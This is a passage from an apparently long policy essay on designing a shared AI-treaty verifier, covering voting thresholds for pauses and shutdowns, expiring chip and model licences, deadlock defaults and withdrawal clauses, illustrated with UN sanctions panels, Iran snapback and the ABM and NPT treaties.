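| A, B and one neutral | 3 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 0% | 100% |
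| A, B and three neutrals | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| A, B and three neutrals | 4 | Under 0.1% | 26.3% | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Real governments would be less predictable. A might hold back from calling for a stop straight after a bad verdict, because that would look like a confession. Still, interests probably affect how quickly a government stops something. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Europe's regulator and others did so on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing is based, was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, on 13 March. That order is consistent with an effect of interests, though this is a single case and the gap was only two days.

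The neutral keyholders' mistakes may not be independent either. If all three rely on the same engineer's report, an error in it will mislead all of them, and having three keyholders will protect no better against that error than having one. They need separate access to the logs and preferably separate advisers.

A and B might also be on the same side, for example if both were cheating and wanted to hide it from a third party, D. They would then need only one neutral vote out of three. The drafters can prevent this by requiring three votes, at least two of them neutral, with the kind of key that Simmons described.

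### Shared control of AI chips

Engineers have given more thought to shared control of the chips that train AI than to shared control of a verifier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chips could refuse to begin a risky training run until several parties had signed the workload. Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared this to permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person unlocks it. They called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. In their view, it could spread power by making it harder to act recklessly alone, or concentrate power among those with a veto. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of those details would be secret.

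Later proposals give governments a similar role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chips start a frontier training run only after all parties have approved it cryptographically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to enforce rules about the chip's use. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that such chips could make oversight of AI more multilateral. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips under an international agreement, four of which include approval by an authority before training.

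Most of these schemes control how something starts, so drafters should be careful about copying them. Requiring every state to approve a training run lets any one of them prevent it, which may be what the treaty intends. But if the verifier also needs every state's approval to keep operating, any state can end the monitoring that the others rely on.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms and put shared control of training runs in the lowest of four feasibility categories. Shared control had no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, who should choose the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would cause. Designs for the switch itself are more developed. One design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small circuits across a chip, and each circuit stops working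 unless it receives fresh authorisation.

Remote disabling also raises a political objection, because whoever controls it has power over every state that uses the chips. An obvious answer is to require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip. As of April 2026, Ansari found that people had proposed this but had not designed it in detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development worldwide. It also lists as open questions what features the Off Switch needs and how to build them.

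A shared verifier requires much less engineering than chips with built-in controls. It needs a lock on a few servers at one or two sites, which both parties can inspect, and ordinary software can count the signatures. The chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough were in use. But a verifier needs the same decisions about who signs and what happens when a signatory stops responding, and nobody has worked those out for chips either.

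### A short pause and a permanent shutdown

The drafters could set a low threshold for a short pause and a high one for permanent shutdown. For example, any party could pause the model for 48 hours, and the technical staff could do the same if an integrity check failed. A permanent shutdown would need three votes out of five.

A pause does little harm if the devices in A and B keep recording, so the parties could tolerate many false pauses to avoid missing almost any necessary ones. Regulators already use temporary powers in this way. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an order lasting up to sixty days when going to court first is impracticable. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX before investigators had established the cause of the crashes, and lifted the order only after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed.

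The pause can also improve the final decision, because better evidence reduces both false and failed shutdowns, whereas changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Suppose an investigation during the pause cuts each neutral keyholder's chance of wrongly voting for a shutdown from 10% to 2%, and of wrongly voting against one from 20% to 5%. The rule of three votes out of five then gives 0.1% false shutdowns and 0.7% failed ones, even if A and B still vote by interest.

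The main objection is that A could order one short pause after another. The US government did something similar after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. It imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and when a court blocked the order, it withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order. Temporary halts can also have lasting effects. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. B might respond to repeated pauses by preparing for the treaty to fail.

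If a pause covered the data feeds as well as the model, A could cheat with two pauses. Its 100,000 chips can perform 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations during a 48-hour pause, and A can save a training run and resume it later, so a second pause would take it past the cap of 10²⁵. The low threshold for ordering a pause should therefore apply only to the model. Each party should also be limited to a fixed number of pauses a year.

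A more cautious design would let each party raise an alarm but not pause the verifier. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. A could have the right to summon the keyholders within hours while the verifier kept running. This prevents abuse of the pause, but a faulty verifier would keep producing accusations in the meantime, and the alarm works only if the keyholders respond quickly. In 2013, passengers on a smoke-filled London Underground train at Holland Park station pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. If the keyholders ignored A's alarm, A might well unplug its own devices, which would do more harm than pausing the model. A limited right to pause therefore seems better than an alarm alone.

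Permanent shutdown should require a higher threshold because rivals who had switched off one verifier might never agree to start another. But four votes out of five would be too many. If B refused, all three neutral keyholders would have to agree, and nearly half of all necessary shutdowns would fail. Three votes, at least two of them neutral, is about the highest threshold the drafters should set.

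B could also refuse to vote for a shutdown and wait for the pause to end, after which a corrupted model would run again. Perez recommends that an emergency stop order set conditions for restarting and specify who may certify that the operators have met them. For the verifier, one condition could be that engineers chosen by the neutral keyholders confirm that the model's weights match the approved copy.

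## Choosing what happens when the parties cannot agree

The keyholders can shut the verifier down with three votes out of five, but rivals will often fail to find three votes for anything. The treaty therefore needs to set a default for what happens to the verifier when they deadlock. A state that likes the default can turn down every proposal without losing anything, so the other state has to offer it something.

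The verifier stays on by default under a stop rule and turns off by default under a run rule with expiring permissions. While A and B cooperate, the choice hardly matters because they renew the permissions on time.

Suppose the verifier has just found A in breach, its permission to operate runs out at the end of the month, and renewal needs signatures from both A and B. A can end verification by refusing to sign, without ordering a shutdown or unplugging a device, and can call the refusal a negotiating position. This lets A escape a correct verdict, but it also protects A from a faulty machine that B was happy to keep. Under a stop rule, where the verifier runs until the parties vote to end it, B benefits from inaction instead. B keeps collecting verdicts against A, true or false, until A finds the votes to stop them.

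If the quarrel is about tariffs, the expiry date helps whichever state can better do without monitoring, and gives that state a fixed day on which to make demands. More frequent renewals create more of these days. Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance of refusing at any one renewal. With one renewal a year, the permission lapses in about 10% of years. With four, it lapses in about 34%. The real gap is probably smaller, because refusals depend on relations between the states and would tend to cluster. But long permissions carry a risk too, since a faulty model with a year's permission can run for a year unless somebody gathers enough votes to stop it.

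### How a permission expires

The most exact description of an expiring permission comes from work on AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed the small circuits, called security blocks, that stop a chip unless they receive fresh authorisation. Each block works through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random one-time number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the power to authorise use.
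3. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Petrie suggests making licences last long enough, perhaps days, to survive a network failure, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. Several parties could hold the signing key jointly. The paper does not cover who they should be or how they should decide.

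He chose expiry over an "off" command because a command may never reach a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. That reason does not apply to a shared verifier, since everyone knows which building in C it occupies. But expiry is still useful there because if the keyholders order a shutdown and C's government refuses to carry it out, the model still stops when its licence runs out. A second copy in E would stop in the same way.

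Two details of the design would cause problems in a treaty. The allowance counts operations, so a verifier that worked slowly would keep running past the intended end date, whereas A and B need a fixed date. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the power goes off. During a deadlock, the verifier would need new signatures to restart after even a one-minute blackout in C, and A could keep it off by refusing to sign. The verifier's lock should instead run on a clock and keep its expiry date through a restart.

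### Separate rules for changing and continuing

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses who must sign updates to chips that enforce agreed rules on AI training and accept new rules only as signed updates. In its basic scheme, every member of a small group of approvers, most likely major states or blocs, must sign each update. An update lasts for a fixed time, for example three months, or about one month early on, when engineers still expect to find bugs. If nobody has installed a new update by then, the chip locks.

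Requiring unanimity prevents approvers from writing rules aimed at one of them, but it also lets the approver least concerned about risk set the limit for all. A majority vote would avoid this problem, but the paper predicts that major states will insist on enough votes to block changes, which would in effect give them a veto.

Combining unanimity with expiry creates a worse problem, because any one approver can lock every chip by rejecting the next update. The paper therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current update while the dispute continues. It is hard to decide how large that group should be. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its own data centres. If an extension needs two of three blocs, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. The paper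 suggests that the signing devices could number everything they sign, so that no approver could issue two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to later research.

A secret extension would be much harder to hide in a shared verifier, because engineers from both sides can check which version is running at one or two sites. Drafters can therefore safely make it easier to keep the current version than to change it. A and B should both have to approve a new version of the model, since either could use an update to hide its own cheating from the verifier. A smaller group should be able to keep the old version running.

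The chip scheme also has a fallback. When its rules expire, a chip could revert to a stricter baseline that still allows small computations, which the paper compares to a bill of rights. This would be hard to build into early chips because the chip must recognise what kind of work it is doing. A verifier's baseline would be simpler. The devices in A and B would keep recording, and an ordinary program would keep adding up each site's declared computing. Only the AI model would need permission that expires. The baseline would preserve the evidence needed for a verdict but would not give either state one.

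The paper also considers keeping the veto, because AI development should perhaps need the consent of every major state. Drafters could apply this to the verifier by linking it to the large training chips in both countries. The chips would then lock if the verifier lapsed, so A would gain nothing by refusing to renew. But the paper points out that a state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Until both sides trust the locks, the link could give a cheating state more reason to refuse.

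### The end of the panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council has tried both defaults on monitoring bodies, with its permanent members on opposite sides. In 2009 it set up a panel of eight experts, appointed by the Secretary-General, to help its sanctions committee on North Korea (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The panel investigated sanctions evasion and reported twice a year. Its mandate lasted one year at a time. Each renewal needed at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France (Radio Free Asia, 2024).

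The Security Council renewed the mandate of its panel of experts on North Korea unanimously every year for fourteen years. In 2024 it postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more talks, but these apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), published the day before the vote. Thirteen members voted to renew, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal, so the mandate ended on 30 April.

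The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, gives two explanations for Russia's veto. Russia's representative said that the panel had become a weapon of the West and recycled newspaper headlines and poor photographs, and that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation in Korea. The American representative said that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Both explanations could be partly true, but the timing favours the American one, since Russia had voted for renewal every year until the panel began reporting on Russia.

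The sanctions had no expiry date, so Russia could lift them only through a new resolution, which the other permanent members could veto. The monitoring had to be renewed, so Russia could end it alone by vetoing the renewal. Before the vote, it had offered to renew the panel if the sanctions also expired after a year. Because the Council had required renewal only for the monitoring, a state under suspicion could easily end the monitoring while the sanctions remained in force.

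A treaty between A and B would have the same weakness if the cap lasted indefinitely but the verifier needed both states' signatures every three months to keep operating. The verifier would go through fourteen renewals in three and a half years, while the panel took fourteen years to go through the same number.

### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The drafters expected that a permanent member might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they wrote a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions that no veto could block.

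Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, describes how sanctions could return under the Iran nuclear deal. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If it adopted none, the earlier sanctions returned automatically. Britain, France or the United States could each block the resolution with a veto. Russia could veto it too, but doing so would have blocked the relief it wanted to protect.

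France, Germany and Britain sent the notification on 28 August 2025, less than two months before resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September the resolution to continue relief got four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, with nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports that the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. That was already 28 September in London, so official statements use both dates.

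The approaching expiry probably hastened the decision, because after October the three European states would have lost the power to restore the sanctions this way. They had offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to serious talks, but by Britain's account Iran had not done so. If a treaty lets one party restore sanctions or other measures only until a set date, that deadline can push the party to act during negotiations that might otherwise have succeeded.

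Russia and China denied that snapback had taken place. Before the vote on 19 September, Russia's representative accused the three European states of violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Mishra reports that he also accused them of skipping the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Britain's representative answered that the resolution required only a notification. When the Council adopted the resolution in 2015, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, had praised its "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*. Ten years later, the two sides disagreed about whether a state had to use those filters before triggering snapback.

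They also disagree about whether the resolution has expired. Russia's delegation told the Council that it had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear question was closed, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. The UN Secretariat, Britain, France and the United States treat the sanctions as in force.

Snapback restored sanctions that Russia or China could have vetoed under the ordinary procedure, but it restored the means of monitoring them less completely. It revived the sanctions committee and a panel of experts, whose members the Council had to approve by consensus. The Council never approved the names Guterres proposed, so the panel existed for a year without members. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported in August that the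 Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year.

On 9 June 2026, Russia and China objected to the UN Security Council discussing the committee's work, but the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to go ahead. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records a US complaint that the two states were holding up a report the committee owed every 90 days. Liberia proposed that UN staff report in the meantime.

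The panel's mandate also needed renewing, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal. Eleven Council members voted for it and two abstained. The sanctions formally stayed in place. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentioned a possible replacement outside the UN, like the one Western states and others set up after the North Korea panel closed. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body. A body outside the Council can avoid the veto, but Russia and China will have little reason to accept its findings.

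The 2015 deal reversed the default for sanctions but left other decisions that needed agreement. A verifier could face the same problem if its treaty lets the model keep running but requires A and B to agree every year on a budget, a chief engineer or the inspectors' names. Each requirement would work like a renewal clause, because either state could stop verification by refusing to agree. The treaty should keep staff in their posts until the parties agree on successors, and keep last year's budget until they adopt a new one.

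No wording can make the losing state accept the outcome. Even if a rule fixes the outcome automatically, a state that dislikes it can deny that the procedure ever began. Drafters can make denial harder by using a trigger that everyone can observe, such as a date, instead of a judgement such as "significant non-performance". They can also name a person, perhaps the head of the neutral keyholders, whose certificate settles whether the trigger has occurred. A state could still reject the certificate, but it would then have to dispute a date and an official it had accepted in advance.

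A software default has an advantage over a legal one because it runs automatically. If the model's licence is valid, servers in C will continue to produce verdicts whether or not A considers them lawful, whereas snapback depended on governments to apply the sanctions it restored. But A can still unplug the devices within its borders that supply the data.

### A refused renewal between A, B and C

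Suppose A and B approve the verifier's model for 90 days at a time. The latest approval runs out at midnight on day 0, and A refuses to renew it because the last monthly verdict found A in breach. The treaty contains four rules for this:

- The keyholders sign each regular licence for 120 days, so the servers have 30 days of grace after the approval ends.
- After that, any three of the five keyholders can extend the current version for 60 days at a time.
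- Nobody can install a new version unless A and B both approve it.
- If an extension fails, the model stops, but the devices and the ordinary adding-up program continue.

On day 1, the model still receives records from both states, the cap still binds both, and verdicts keep their legal weight. The treaty has to provide for verdicts to keep that weight, and C's domestic permission has to last as long as the longest extension, or A will argue that the verdicts are void. Nobody has to sign anything during the grace period, so an absent or frightened keyholder cannot end the monitoring by failing to sign. The keyholders can still order a shutdown if they find a fault.

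The keyholders must decide by day 30 whether the model continues. A refuses again. B signs, and the model continues if at least two of the three neutral keyholders also sign. They have had a month to examine A's complaint about the verdict, and having to sign gives them a reason to do so. Otherwise, the model stops that night. B then stops receiving verdicts, but the devices keep recording the evidence. Suppose the model stays off until day 90 and can process records twice as fast as they arrive. It will need another 60 days to catch up, because new records keep arriving while it works through the old ones.

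If the extension was approved, it expires on day 90 and the keyholders vote again. The model is still running, but nobody has updated it for at least three months. A may by then have new chips or new ways to disguise training that the model cannot recognise, and more of its verdicts will be "undetermined". The seals on A's devices may also be due for inspection, and A can refuse the engineers entry unless they already have visas.

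The staged arrangement avoids the worst result of each simple default:

| | Stops unless A and B both renew | Runs until three of five keyholders order a stop | Grace period, then extension by three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Model off; A may argue that its duty to send data has lapsed too | Model on | Model on, with no signatures needed |
| Day 30 | Model off; if A unplugged its devices on day 1, its chips could have done about 10 times the capped amount of training | Model on, though nobody has had to review it | Model on if three sign; otherwise only the devices and the ordinary program |
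| Day 90 | Model off; the possible amount is now about 31 times the cap | Model on, in an ageing version | Three signatures needed again, for an ageing version |
| Who gains from deadlock | A, whether or not it cheated | B, even if the verdict was false | Neither automatically; the neutral keyholders decide |

A can still unplug its devices on day 31 and declare that the extension does not bind it, much as Russia and China declared that snapback had not happened. The model would then continue to assess B and return "undetermined" for A. B would have no proof of a forbidden training run, but it would know the date A stopped sending data and that A had agreed to a treaty requiring it to continue.

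## Writing the withdrawal clause

A state that loses every vote about the verifier can still leave the treaty. Leaving gives it much of what it would gain from a shutdown, and no keyholder has to agree. A treaty cannot stop a determined state from leaving, but its drafters can decide how much notice the other states get and which duties the departing state keeps.

Many arms control treaties cover withdrawal in a supreme-interests clause. The most instructive cases come from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the other NPT members comply.

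Article XV of the ABM Treaty and Article X of the NPT both let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. An ABM party had to give the other side six months' notice, while an NPT party must give three months' notice to every other party and the UN Security Council. Under both treaties, the notice must include a statement of the events.

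### Who judges the reasons

On the most natural reading of the NPT's withdrawal clause, the leaving state judges its own reasons. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, relies on the words "if it decides" and concludes that other states may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. The only limit he finds is the general duty to carry out treaties in good faith, which rules out withdrawing on a pretext. He also cites a 2007 American working paper, which conceded that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the ground that its reasons are frivolous.

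Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, read the ABM clause in much the same way, and other lawyers replied to him. Cédric van Assche argued that a court could determine whether extraordinary events had happened, even if only the state could weigh its interests. André de Hoogh agreed that a court could interpret the phrase, but pointed out that a case was unlikely to reach the International Court of Justice because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. David Sloss, who had worked on North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice inside the US government, thought the whole question was political.

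Van Assche has a point, because the words "related to the subject matter" hardly limit a withdrawing state if it alone decides whether its reasons qualify. But even if a court could refuse A's exit, its ruling would not stop A from unplugging its devices. A more modest rule would let the neutral keyholders publish an opinion on A's reasons within, say, 30 days, but not block the exit. A would then find it harder to present a tariff dispute as a threat from AI.

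The drafters could also list the acceptable reasons for withdrawal, as Britain and the United States tried to do in 1962 for a partial ban on nuclear tests. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) gives the three grounds then discussed: a breach by another party, tests by a state outside the treaty that endangered the withdrawing state, and explosions that nobody could trace. The withdrawing state could also have called a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

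The negotiators dropped the list during the 1963 talks in Moscow. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no hint that the clause was about China, which was close to its first nuclear test. To avoid mentioning China, the negotiators settled on "extraordinary events", a vague phrase that lawyers have argued over ever since.

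All three of the 1962 grounds have equivalents in a treaty on AI: B might train a model above the cap, a state outside the treaty might do so, or a model that plainly took more than 10²⁵ operations to train might appear with no sign of who trained it. The verifier could help to confirm a breach by B, but it has no devices in states outside the treaty. Nobody can list every good reason for leaving in advance, and a state with an unlisted reason will stretch a listed one to fit. A short list ending with the old general phrase would at least make the departing state explain why none of the specific grounds applied.

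### Why the Security Council gets a copy

The American and Soviet negotiators of the NPT reused the 1963 wording and added the written statement of events and notice to the Security Council. Brazil objected to the Council's involvement in 1968, arguing that the Council's job was to keep the peace and that it should have no part in the mechanics of leaving a treaty. It also objected that some Council members would not be parties to the NPT. Romania wanted to delete the statement because it thought the contents of the notice were the withdrawing state's own business.

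The American delegate answered that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. His Soviet colleague added that the other parties should hear the explanation directly from the withdrawing state, and that it would help the Council do its work. The wording did not change. Egypt had wanted a stricter clause that allowed withdrawal only after a breach or after a third state had supplied nuclear weapons. Nielsen and Simpson note that the looser wording suited West Germany and Italy, which wanted to be free to leave if NATO broke up.

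Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, argue that the UN Security Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. Nielsen and Simpson think the Council may judge a state's reasons for leaving but not veto the exit. The disagreement matters less in practice because the Council's power to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and doesn't depend on Article X of the NPT. The withdrawal notice gives the Council three months to discuss the state's written reasons before the exit takes effect.

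The Security Council can use the notice period only if no permanent member objects. If A and B were the United States and China, each could veto any resolution against its own exit, so sending the Council a copy of the withdrawal notice would do little more than publicize the exit. The copy would matter more if a smaller party such as D were leaving.

The withdrawal clause for a verification system also needs to require notice to C and the keyholders. C is not a party, but its technicians have to disconnect the withdrawing state's feeds on the right day, and the keyholders have to prepare for losing a member. The notice period should start when the joint commission records the notice, so that A cannot claim to have sent it weeks earlier. It should end at a stated hour in a stated time zone, so that the withdrawal is not given two different dates, as the return of sanctions on Iran was.

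### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

In May 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would build missile defences that the ABM Treaty did not allow. Kirgis at first expected him to rely on the general legal doctrine of changed circumstances, but by August a senior official, John Bolton, had said that the United States might use the treaty's Article XV.

On 13 December 2001 the United States sent Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine formal notes of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the text. The United States gave four reasons: the Soviet Union no longer existed, various states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some of them had recently shown they were ready to use such weapons against the United States, and several states were developing long-range missiles. The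 withdrawal took effect six months later, in June 2002.

The reasons the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty fit the withdrawal clause loosely. Bush referred to the attacks of 11 September, but missile defences would not have stopped the airliners used in them. Joyner observes that the United States described a changed world without citing specific events. Yet no state, including Russia, claimed that the withdrawal was unlawful. Kirgis warned at the time that if Russia accepted these reasons, other states might use them as a precedent for leaving other treaties. Joyner later used them this way to argue that Iran could leave the NPT.

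The United States followed the withdrawal procedure in Article XV of the ABM Treaty. It named the clause, gave its reasons and stayed in for the full six months. Russia's parliament had made its approval of START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons, conditional on the ABM Treaty, and Bunn and Timerbaev report that START II ended as a result of the withdrawal. Drafters who tie the verifier to other agreements give each party more reason to stay, but they also increase what everyone loses if a party leaves anyway.

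### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure and accepted no inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and in March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise and what it called the inspectors' lack of impartiality. It did not offer to let inspectors in during the three-month notice period.

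China would not support an order from the Security Council, and the Council only passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider. In June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended its notice and began talks with the United States. The talks led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

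That deal collapsed late in 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and that they left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993.

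*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that most governments expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, three months after North Korea announced it. China blocked a critical statement on 8 April, and the Security Council met behind closed doors the next day and expressed concern. After the three months ended, Voice of America's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan still considered North Korea a party because the North had not followed the withdrawal procedure.

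There are therefore three answers to when North Korea left: in January 2003, in April 2003, or never.

The January date is the hardest to defend. The notice period gives other states time to respond, and they had stopped responding to the 1993 notice when North Korea suspended it. Bunn and Timerbaev also point out that a state reviving an old notice has to rely on its original reasons, which in this case meant a military exercise ten years earlier. The notice did not include North Korea's newer complaints about President Bush's "axis of evil" speech and the threat of an American first strike.

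The Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada makes the case for April, and Joyner follows him. In their view, the rules on notice are duties, and a state that breaks them owes some form of reparation but has still withdrawn. Asada compares these rules to the UN Charter's requirement that states report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but that does not make their self-defence unlawful. ASIL's *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing* also concludes that a faulty notice doesn't necessarily make a withdrawal invalid.

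Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT, think that North Korea's reasons for withdrawing never met the standard. The exercises had taken place many times and involved no nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that bias among inspectors would be unrelated to the treaty's subject. This is less convincing, because the IAEA uses inspections to check compliance with the NPT. The United States also told the 2005 review conference that withdrawal was a sovereign right, which is hard to reconcile with their reading. They consider that statement inconsistent with the American position in the original negotiations.

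April is the best answer, because the clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state and by April the other members had received the full notice they were due. Many governments still reject that answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United States and others treat North Korea as a party in breach. The members have not settled the matter collectively either. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, for the third time in a row, and L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that negotiators had already removed every reference to North Korea from the draft.

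One sentence in the AI treaty would prevent disputes over leftover days, by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any later withdrawal needs a new notice, new reasons and the full notice period. Without that sentence, state A could give six months' notice, suspend it with one day to go, revive it two years later and claim that only one day remained. A could then finish a forbidden training run within four days of state B hearing about the revival.

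Under this rule, A has less reason to suspend its notice while talks continue, because it would lose all the days it has served. Such a suspension can be valuable: North Korea's in 1993 led to a freeze on its plutonium production that lasted most of a decade. The drafters could therefore let a withdrawing state postpone its exit once, for up to 60 days, with its feeds running and the cap still in force. B's preparations would still be up to date when the postponement ended. After 60 days, the notice would lapse.

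### Treaties that restrict leaving

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows a party to leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

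Article 62 also gives states a narrow ground for withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, which Kirgis breaks into several conditions. The original circumstances must have existed when the parties made the treaty and must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, and it must radically transform the remaining duties.

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If such a state exists, he would allow withdrawal for extraordinary events. He also suggests that Article 62 might apply if an outsider gained the means to overtake the members. That seems doubtful, because the negotiators would certainly have foreseen the most obvious danger to any AI treaty. His main precedent, the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is also imperfect,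 because that treaty let a party end it on two years' notice once a minimum term had passed, and Japan did so.

Omitting a withdrawal clause would be risky in a treaty between two states. Bunn and Timerbaev note that the law implies a right to withdraw more readily when a treaty has only two parties. If A and B want to forbid withdrawal, they should say so in the treaty.

The parties probably shouldn't want to prohibit withdrawal. State A controls the devices on its own territory, and if it has no lawful way out, it can unplug them without warning. An exit clause lets A leave the cap without breaking the treaty, as long as it keeps the feeds on until the notice period ends. State B gives up A's promise to stay, which it could not enforce, and gets some months of warning.

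The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly restricts withdrawal. Article 17 requires twelve months' notice, and a state that is party to an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict is over. No state has used the article, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The restriction is meant to prevent a state from withdrawing when it is most tempted to. But great powers are often fighting somewhere, so a similar rule could keep A bound for years because of a war that has nothing to do with AI. And if A were at war with B, the rule would be unlikely to keep A sending data to B's inspectors.

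In 2004, during preparations for the 2005 NPT review conference, Germany proposed another restriction, that a state breaking the treaty should not be able to leave it. Bunn and Rhinelander supported this. The restriction makes sense when the inspectors are people and other people can dispute their findings. Under a shared verifier it would be dangerous, because a false verdict that A was in breach would also take away A's legal right to leave the system that produced the verdict. If the treaty includes such a bar, it should apply only after the neutral keyholders have confirmed the verdict from the records.

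### A draft treaty that takes the leaver's chips

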